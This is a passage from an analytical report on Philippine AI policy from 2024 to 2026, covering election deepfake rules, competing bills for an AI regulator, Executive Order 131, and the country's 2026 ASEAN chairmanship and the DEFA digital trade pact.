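The newer work is at an earlier stage. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* reviews the first year of the institute's main AI programme. More than 400 researchers, officials and small-business staff had attended training. One prototype recognises jeepneys, tricycles and motorcycles in Manila traffic so that traffic lights can respond to them. Foreign-trained models struggle to recognise these vehicles. Another prototype makes 3D copies of museum specimens. Pilots of both were planned for the second year. These projects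 are useful but small compared with a strategy meant to make AI a driver of the whole economy by 2028.

The trade secretary in 2024, Fred Pascual, wanted to break down "silos", and in 2026 Franz de Leon, who runs the DOST's technology institute, made much the same complaint, that AI projects had stayed "siloed". The DTI called CAIR the country's first AI hub, and the DOST then called NAICRI its first institutional anchor for AI research. Solidum said NAICRI would keep AI capability from depending on "a single budget cycle, or a single administration", according to *AI, data-driven governance lead discussions at DOST ASTICON 2026*. But the DOST set up the centre under one of its own programmes, so a later administration could close it more easily than a body created by Congress.

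Business leaders who advise Marcos wanted faster progress. They recommended a National AI Implementation Task Force, Esguerra reported in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*.

### Deepfakes and the 2025 election

AI fakes played little part in the presidential election of May 2022, which came before cheap voice-cloning tools. In the best-known Philippine case, from April 2024, an online video carried a fake recording of Marcos's voice that seemed to order the armed forces to act against a foreign country. The palace said he had given no such order. Philippine and Chinese ships were confronting each other in the South China Sea at the time, so the recording could have done harm well beyond domestic politics.

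In September 2024, the Commission on Elections (Comelec), the constitutional body that runs Philippine elections, issued Resolution 11064 for the May 2025 midterm elections. It required candidates and parties to disclose any use of AI in their campaign material and to register their official social media accounts, websites and other online campaign platforms. Comelec also banned using deepfakes and fake accounts to spread election disinformation, and treated violations as election offences.

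These rules work best against people Comelec can identify. It can easily trace an unlabelled AI video posted from a candidate's registered page, but anonymous accounts are harder to trace and their owners have no reason to register. The Marcos recording would have been a hard case for the same reason. Fact-checkers found deepfakes during the 2025 campaign, though older methods such as misleading captions and edited clips remained common.

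Comelec wrote the resolution for one election. A bill on the "fair use" of social media and AI in elections would put similar rules into law, but it was still pending in August 2026. The president and congressional leaders have agreed to support the bill, according to a list published by their joint council, LEDAC (2026).

### The disinformation bill

The House moved faster on a broader measure, passing House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, on 3 June 2026 by 286 votes to 3 with seven abstentions. According to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026), the bill targets troll farms, bot networks and foreign influence operations. It also covers AI-generated or manipulated images, video and audio that someone releases without disclosure in order to mislead the public. A person who knowingly spreads false information, intending to cause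 verifiable public harm or threaten national security, could face six to 12 years in prison and a fine of P500,000 to P2 million.

Media advocates feared that a bill against online disinformation could threaten freedom of speech, Eco-Business reported in *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*. They urged lawmakers to write a general AI law first, with safeguards covering transparency, privacy, discrimination and effects on workers.

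The bill's supporters can point to its intent requirement and its exemptions for protected speech. These would help a defendant at trial but would do less to reassure a journalist deciding whether to publish, because a prosecutor could still bring a case and the minimum sentence is six years. "National security" is also a broad term for a criminal law. A narrower bill on undisclosed deepfakes would have addressed much of the concern about AI without making courts judge so many other kinds of false statement. In August LEDAC still listed the bill as pending, outside its top group of priorities.

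### Who would regulate AI

Versions of the general AI law that the advocates wanted have been before Congress since at least 2023, when House Bill 7396 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA). That bill lapsed when the 19th Congress ended in mid-2025. In the present Congress, House Bill 9582 proposes AIDA again and would attach it to the DOST, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

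Other lawmakers proposed different regulators. Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25 would create a National AI Commission, according to ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*. Martin Romualdez, House speaker until September 2025, and two colleagues filed House Bill 13, and Representative Raymond Adrian Salceda filed House Bill 57. A House working group has since drafted a substitute bill that merges the House proposals.

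| Proposal | Regulator | Where it would sit | Notable feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House Bill 9582 | AIDA | DOST | Stricter duties for high-risk systems |
| Senate Bill 25 | National AI Commission | DOST | Exclusive jurisdiction over all AI matters |
| House Bill 13 | Expert council and AI Board | Council under the DICT; board of six agencies with the DICT in the chair | Board must act unanimously |
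| House Bill 57 | Bureau of AI Systems | DICT | Power to suspend dangerous systems |
| House substitute bill | Philippine AI Commission | DICT | No powers until it meets readiness requirements |

House Bill 13 has the weakest design. Under the text in Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), the council would write policy and a code of ethics, and the board would investigate, inspect and impose fines. The board's members would come from the DICT, the DOST, the DTI, the intellectual property office, the privacy commission and the national intelligence coordinating agency. Because all of them would have to agree, the DTI could block a fine against a company it was trying to attract. The bill would also create a National Center for AI Research under the DICT, which would be the country's third such centre unless it absorbed the others.

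Salceda's bureau would be stronger but less independent. *HB-00057* (Policy Observatory, 2025) would let it register AI systems, review high-risk ones before use, issue subpoenas and order a system's suspension. High-risk systems would include many of those used in health, finance, policing and government decisions. The bureau's interpretations of the law would bind every government office and private company unless the Supreme Court reversed them. But the DICT secretary would appoint its director and directly control its work. The bill would also ban social scoring and real-time mass surveillance without judicial oversight, a rule that could have applied to the Safe Philippines cameras.

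Several of the bills contain an AI "bill of rights". The five rights in House Bill 13 cover unsafe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. They closely follow the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that the White House published in 2022 as non-binding guidance. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) reports that House Bills 2827 and 3195 also list five rights. House Bill 57 has eight, including a "right to non-obsolescence", which would entitle workers displaced by AI to retraining and employment protections.

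House Bill 13 takes a different approach to workers. Its sponsors say it would stop employers from making decisions based solely on AI outputs, and its council would have to find ways to protect people from job losses. These provisions could matter to call-centre staff, but they would not give freelance data labellers a minimum wage.

### The House substitute bill

The substitute bill has the same name as House Bill 13, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. Representative Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the working group, described it to business leaders on 30 June 2026. It combines 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech, according to The Manila Times. Its core features include a bill of rights for AI users and bans on AI-generated abuse imagery and AI-enabled vote manipulation. Benitez said the drafters had compared foreign frameworks but not copied them, and that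 regulation should address risk without stifling innovation.

More of the bill's provisions are about building AI than restricting it, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026). The bill would fund computing access for Filipino researchers and promote AI in schools and small businesses. Both aims have been in government plans since 2021. A law would secure them more firmly than a departmental roadmap, although Congress would still have to fund them each year. The Manila Times did not list worker protection among the bill's core features.

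Researchers at the University of the Philippines polled people from government, industry, universities and civil society about the draft in May. Their forum had 138 participants, and UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* gives the results:

- 82% wanted a law of general principles, with agencies to write the detailed rules.
- 52% favoured four risk tiers: prohibited, high, limited and minimal.
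- 78% supported graduated penalties, and 92% supported imprisonment as a penalty.
- 51% preferred a commission as the regulator, but they split over where to put it: 39% chose the DICT, 35% the DOST and 17% the president's office.

The researchers counted the 52% support for four tiers as agreement, which is generous, and people who attend a forum on AI law are not typical of the public. The last result is the most informative, because even specialists could not agree on which department should be in charge. The poll also exposed gaps in the draft. The draft would register AI systems but not the companies behind them, although 57% wanted both, and it did not address whether the national law would override local AI ordinances.

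The researchers presented these findings at the working group's second meeting, on 13 July 2026, which about 60 people attended. The bill is not known to have advanced since then. The full committee has to approve the text before the House can vote on it. The AI law was on neither of LEDAC's two main lists in August. The council named only a "National AI Development Plan Bill", as an upcoming priority, and that bill may not create a regulator. If Congress does not pass the bills by mid-2028, they will lapse again.

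### Too much regulation or too little independence

Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argued that Congress was trying to regulate an AI economy the country does not have, while AI threatened the routine work that its outsourcing industry depends on.

Ferrer is right about the economy. Few of the companies that develop advanced models are in the Philippines, and a Philippine regulator would have little leverage over those abroad. Rules for developers could therefore fall mostly on small local firms. But a system can harm people wherever its maker is based. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already makes decisions affecting Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring and public services. The banks, employers and agencies that use those systems are subject to Philippine law. Ferrer's point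 about the economy is therefore a good reason to put most of the duties on users of AI, but not to go without a law.

The Commission on Human Rights, an independent constitutional body, wanted a stronger law. Its *Position Paper on House Bills* called for one "mother bill" that would require human rights impact assessments in advance, continuous work to reduce bias, registration of AI systems and an independent oversight body.

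The House has followed the first part of this advice by merging the bills. Some of the original bills also come close to following the advice on assessments. House Bill 13 calls for testing before deployment and for a report on discrimination risks, to be made public "whenever possible". None of the five proposals clearly makes the regulator independent. Each assigns regulation to a body under a department or to a board of government agencies, although the government is itself likely to be a large user of AI. A regulator under the DICT might have to rule on the DICT's own systems. Under the substitute bill's readiness requirements, the commission may also never qualify to use its powers if Congress underfunds it.

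### Executive Order 131

While the bill waited, Marcos settled part of the argument over leadership. On 12 November 2026 he signed Executive Order 131, which adopted a national AI governance framework and created a National AI Council. The council reports directly to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The executive secretary, who runs the president's office, is the chair, and the head of the planning department, DEPDev, is the vice chair, so the leadership did not go to the DTI, the DOST or the DICT.

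DEPDev, which had drafted the framework, intended it as the government's formal policy on AI, with the DOST and the DICT continuing to run programmes, according to *AI governance framework coming*. The framework covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, risk-based policy tools, and resources. Castro said the president wanted "a unified direction", Docot reported in *Castro* (2026). The council's job is to coordinate and monitor the government's AI work, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

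The House's research department had recommended this arrangement as a stopgap until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation*. The council may stop departments from duplicating each other's work, which the two strategies failed to do. But an executive order cannot create new crimes or set prison terms, and a later president can revoke it. Marcos's term and the present Congress both end in June 2028.

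## The Philippines as ASEAN chair and its international position on AI, 2023–2026

Two days after Marcos signed Executive Order 131, ASEAN economic ministers signed a binding digital trade pact in Manila. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) was the largest economic result of the Philippines' year as chair. It covers AI, but probably commits members only to cooperate on it. By then, an earlier Philippine plan for a regional AI law was no longer being discussed publicly.

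### What ASEAN already had

ASEAN has 11 members and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The chair, which changes every year, hosts the summits, proposes priorities and issues a statement on what the leaders agreed, but it cannot make other members accept a rule. Under ASEAN's charter, some members can start carrying out an economic commitment before others if all members agree. In September 2023, ASEAN leaders gave the Philippines the 2026 chairmanship, skipping Myanmar, whose army had seized power two years earlier.

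The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. It also advises organisations to decide how much human control a system needs by weighing how likely and how serious any harm would be. For example, a company might let software recommend films unaided but have a person approve every loan refusal. In ASEAN's *2024 Singapore Declaration* (2024), the region's digital ministers named the guide among the guidelines they would use to build trust in digital services.

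An expanded guide in early 2025 covered the risks of generative AI, such as false answers, deepfakes, copyright infringement and leaks of private data. It recommended incident reporting, testing and ways to trace where content came from. A Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 then suggested steps governments could take. None of the three documents includes penalties.

Members also started from very different positions. Only six had explicit AI strategies, according to *Harnessing AI for ASEAN’s Future*, a brief from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA). ERIA wanted governments to write AI commitments into DEFA, which would have made at least some of the commitments binding. Malaysia, the 2025 chair, had championed an ASEAN AI Safety Network and planned to host its permanent secretariat, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for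 safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. That made it harder for the Philippines to claim AI safety as its own project.

### The plan for a regional AI law

Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the House, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that the Philippines would present a legal framework for AI, based on its own draft legislation, to ASEAN when it took the chair in 2026. He did not publish a text. The bills then before the House, including the 2023 AIDA bill, give the best idea of what he had in mind.

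Romualdez's plan had little chance of success. The Philippine law it was supposed to follow is still pending, so the country had no finished model to offer. The president directs foreign policy, and Romualdez was no longer speaker when the chairmanship began. Other ASEAN members had also chosen a different approach, and the bloc published its voluntary guide about two weeks after he spoke. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, which made it a more obvious model for the region than the Philippines.

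Marcos's agenda for the chairmanship, launched in November 2025, proposed how governments should use AI and did not require anyone to pass a law. *Speech by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the National Launch* lists three priorities: "Peace and Security Anchors, Prosperity Corridors, and People Empowerment". Marcos put AI under the first, saying the chairmanship would promote its responsible and ethical use to help ASEAN anticipate and respond to security threats.

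### The Cebu summit

By the first summit of the year, in Cebu on 8 May 2026, AI had become mainly an economic subject. The AI commitments in the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026) concern small firms, computing power, health care and education. The statement's section on political and security cooperation does not mention AI.

The leaders welcomed 19 "priority economic deliverables" the Philippines had set for the year. These covered trade and investment, digital transformation, small firms, creative industries and sustainability, and included using AI to help MSMEs and health services. The leaders also "looked forward to" a declaration on AI-powered MSME growth, which would turn these initiatives into region-wide action. In Cebu they adopted declarations on maritime cooperation and young people's role in climate action, but not the one on AI.

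Micro, small and medium-sized enterprises make up about 95% of ASEAN's businesses, so the choice of subject was sensible. It was also uncontroversial, because even a government that would refuse to let ASEAN regulate its AI companies has no reason to oppose training for small businesses.

The Philippines' most specific idea was an AI MSME Hub. GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) accurately presented it as a Philippine proposal that the leaders had welcomed, since they did not set it up. The hub would offer small firms AI tools, training and advice. It would also share "industrial scale" resources to help with what the leaders called a "sovereign compute gap", meaning that members lack computing power under their own control. The statement gives no budget or opening date.

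ASEAN leaders also welcomed the group's first shared supercomputing facility, which all members can use. Its graphics chips deliver 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations a second. That is the output of between four and about 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision used in the count. Leading AI companies train models on more than 100,000 chips of that class. The facility could be valuable to university researchers, but it will not bring ASEAN's computing capacity level with those companies'.

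The leaders expected the Philippines to host an ASEAN AI Summit in September, where companies would give their views and form partnerships. No agreement from the summit is known.

In July, the foreign ministers met their counterparts from partner countries. They welcomed the end of the DEFA negotiations and looked forward to the signing in November, according to ASEAN's final statement (2026). ASEAN had opened the talks in September 2023, more than two years before the Philippines took the chair. The Philippines deserves credit for finishing the agreement and getting it signed on time, but most of the negotiating happened under earlier chairs.

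### What DEFA says about AI

All 11 ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 14 November, Silvestre reported in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (2026). It replaces a 2019 e-commerce agreement and is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). Its subjects include electronic payments, digital identity, data transfers between countries, consumer protection and cybersecurity.

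Press reports generally list AI among the subjects on which DEFA sets common rules. In Cebu, the leaders described this part of the agreement more narrowly, as "cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI", while they listed payments, data flows and data protection without limiting them to cooperation. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, an article republished by the Vietnamese chamber of commerce (VCCI), also treats AI as a topic negotiators added under emerging technologies. Most likely, members have to work together on AI but do not have to ban, license or test any system. The rules on data may affect AI companies more than the part on AI does, because developers and outsourcing firms often need to move data across borders.

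DEFA also lets members join projects at different times. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that countries ready for a project could begin and others could join later. For instance, those willing to exchange data in one sector could do so with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. Countries that are ready don't have to wait for the rest, but a firm in Manila may find that a regional arrangement covers only some of the countries where it wants to sell.

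The agreement is due to take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. The Philippines may take longer. In March 2026 a trade department official told BusinessWorld that the country would have to ratify the agreement. If the government treats DEFA as a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate must agree. The Philippines signed the last big regional trade pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, in November 2020, and the Senate approved it more than two years later, in February 2023.

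### Who would gain from the pact

Trade secretary Cristina Roque said DEFA could help double the region's digital economy from $1 trillion to $2 trillion by 2030 (Romero-Alcazar, 2026, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework to Double Southeast Asia's Market to $2T*). The $1 trillion is what current trends would produce by 2030 without the pact (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*).

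That baseline looks too high. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Singapore's trade ministry cited at the signing, put the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and projected that it would pass $1 trillion only by 2035. Reaching $2 trillion from $368 billion in four years would require growth of about 53% a year, roughly three times the 17% the report projected for 2026. The two estimates may count different activities, but the gap is large enough that Roque's figure is best read as an aspiration.

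Roque expected MSMEs to reach more customers, but she said governments still had to put policies, infrastructure and systems in place after signing so that the benefits "are not limited to those with the greatest resources". *Defa opens Asean opportunities for Singapore SMEs* (Yeo, 2026) reports that business leaders in Singapore thought their own smaller firms might also need more support to use the pact. Singapore is the region's richest economy, so if its small companies are not ready, many in the Philippines are probably further behind.

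The government also expected new jobs in outsourcing and digital services, and Silvestre reported that freelancers could benefit. Simpler payments might help someone selling design work to a client in Jakarta. But the outsourcing industry's main customers are American, as are the companies behind platforms such as Remotasks. The United States is not a party to DEFA, so the pact offers little help to a data labeller whose pay an American platform has withheld.

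### Promises and outcomes

Marcos handed the signed agreement to ASEAN's secretary-general when the Manila summit opened on 15 November, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). He told the other leaders that members had negotiated more than 100 outcome documents during the year. He also pledged to complete all 19 economic deliverables before the end of 2026, Millenas reported in *Priority economic deliverables to be completed before PH ends ASEAN chairship* (2026). That pledge implies some were unfinished, although ministers had endorsed the deliverables' outcomes the day before, according to Romero-Alcazar. Officials may have been counting an agreed plan as an outcome.

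| Promise | When made | Position after the Manila summit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional legal framework on AI | January 2024 | Not among the known results |
| Responsible use of AI for security | November 2025 | No agreed text known; absent from the security section of the Cebu statement |
| Signing of DEFA | Priority for 2026 | Signed on 14 November; due in force in May 2027 |
| Leaders' declaration on AI-powered MSME growth | May 2026 | Adoption unconfirmed |
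| AI MSME Hub | May 2026 | Leaders welcomed the proposal; no confirmed opening |
| ASEAN AI Summit in September | May 2026 | No agreement known |
| 19 economic deliverables | Set for 2026 | Ministers endorsed the outcomes; Marcos promised completion by year-end |

The most important uncertainty in the table is whether leaders adopted the declaration on MSMEs, the only new AI document they had said they expected to adopt. They adopted a declaration on space cooperation, which was also promised in Cebu, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Asean adopts first space cooperation declaration* (2026). The AI declaration may be among the 100 or more documents. Even if it is, a leaders' declaration is a political commitment, and a member that ignored it would face no legal consequence.

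*Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that Marcos called the chairmanship a success. He has a reasonable case on trade, since all 11 governments signed a binding agreement on schedule. His case is weaker on AI, because the number of documents indicates little about what they require. The Philippines had once promised ASEAN an AI law, but it ended the year with an agreement that probably requires only cooperation. A more ambitious text might have failed, though, because any member could have blocked it.

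Marcos passed the chair to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on 17 November. Wong chose "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme for 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Singapore will chair ASEAN when DEFA is due to take effect, and Gan wants the first projects ready by then. He named projects on digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, but none on AI.

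### AI safety and military AI

Outside ASEAN, the Philippines joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. It also joined a ministerial statement on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024. Neither is binding. The Philippines has no national AI safety institute like Britain's or Singapore's, so it depends largely on other countries to test advanced models.

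The Philippines has asked for binding rules on military AI at the UN while accepting voluntary ones for commercial AI in ASEAN. These positions are compatible, since a ban on certain weapons would cost Philippine companies very little. In 2022 the Philippines joined a group of countries in proposing a new binding protocol on autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons. The protocol would require meaningful human control over the use of force. In December 2023 the Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific governments on autonomous weapons. The United States, its main military ally, has preferred non-binding principles.

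### Chips and minerals between the United States and China

The Philippines is already part of the chip supply chain, mostly assembling, testing and packaging chips designed elsewhere. Electronics make up more than half of its goods exports. The country is also one of the world's largest producers of nickel, which is used in batteries and electronics, but it exports much of it as unprocessed ore. In *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race*, Magsaysay (2026) reports that finance secretary Frederick Go said the country was positioning itself for a larger share of the global technology and AI race.

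The American offer is Pax Silica, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, among countries the United States trusts. Singapore was among the first to sign its declaration. Pax Silica appeals to the Philippines because it could bring investment in processing and more advanced chip work, which earn more than ore and assembly.

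On 16 November, the day before President Donald Trump was due in Manila, the Philippine foreign ministry would not discuss a Pax Silica signing, according to a headline on the Daily Tribune's *ASEAN 2025* news page. It is unclear what, if anything, the two governments signed during the visit. The Pax Silica declaration is not a treaty, so signing it would not by itself oblige the Philippines to stop selling ore to China.

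Through ASEAN, the Philippines has an older link with Washington on AI that includes the whole region. ASEAN and the United States adopted a leaders' statement on AI in 2024, and the statement of their next summit, published by ASEAN (2025), recalled their shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential of AI". By contrast, each country chooses whether to join Pax Silica, and not every ASEAN member would want to.

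China has been the main buyer of Philippine nickel ore and is a large market for Philippine electronics. Neither the fears about Huawei in 2018 and 2019 nor the clashes in the South China Sea have ended that trade. In October 2025, China and ASEAN signed an upgrade of their free trade agreement, with new provisions on the digital economy. Premier Li Qiang later visited Manila, where he praised China's "extraordinary" ties with ASEAN and called for unity against outside interference, according to Interaksyon's *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (2026).

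As chair, the Philippines had to endorse wording that both the United States and China could accept. The Cebu leaders wanted any regional framework on critical minerals to be "open, market-oriented, transparent and rules-based", with more of the processing done in Southeast Asia. American or Chinese investors could fund that processing. A supply chain reserved for trusted partners would be harder to reconcile with the word "open". From 2027, the Philippines can negotiate with Washington without also speaking for ASEAN.
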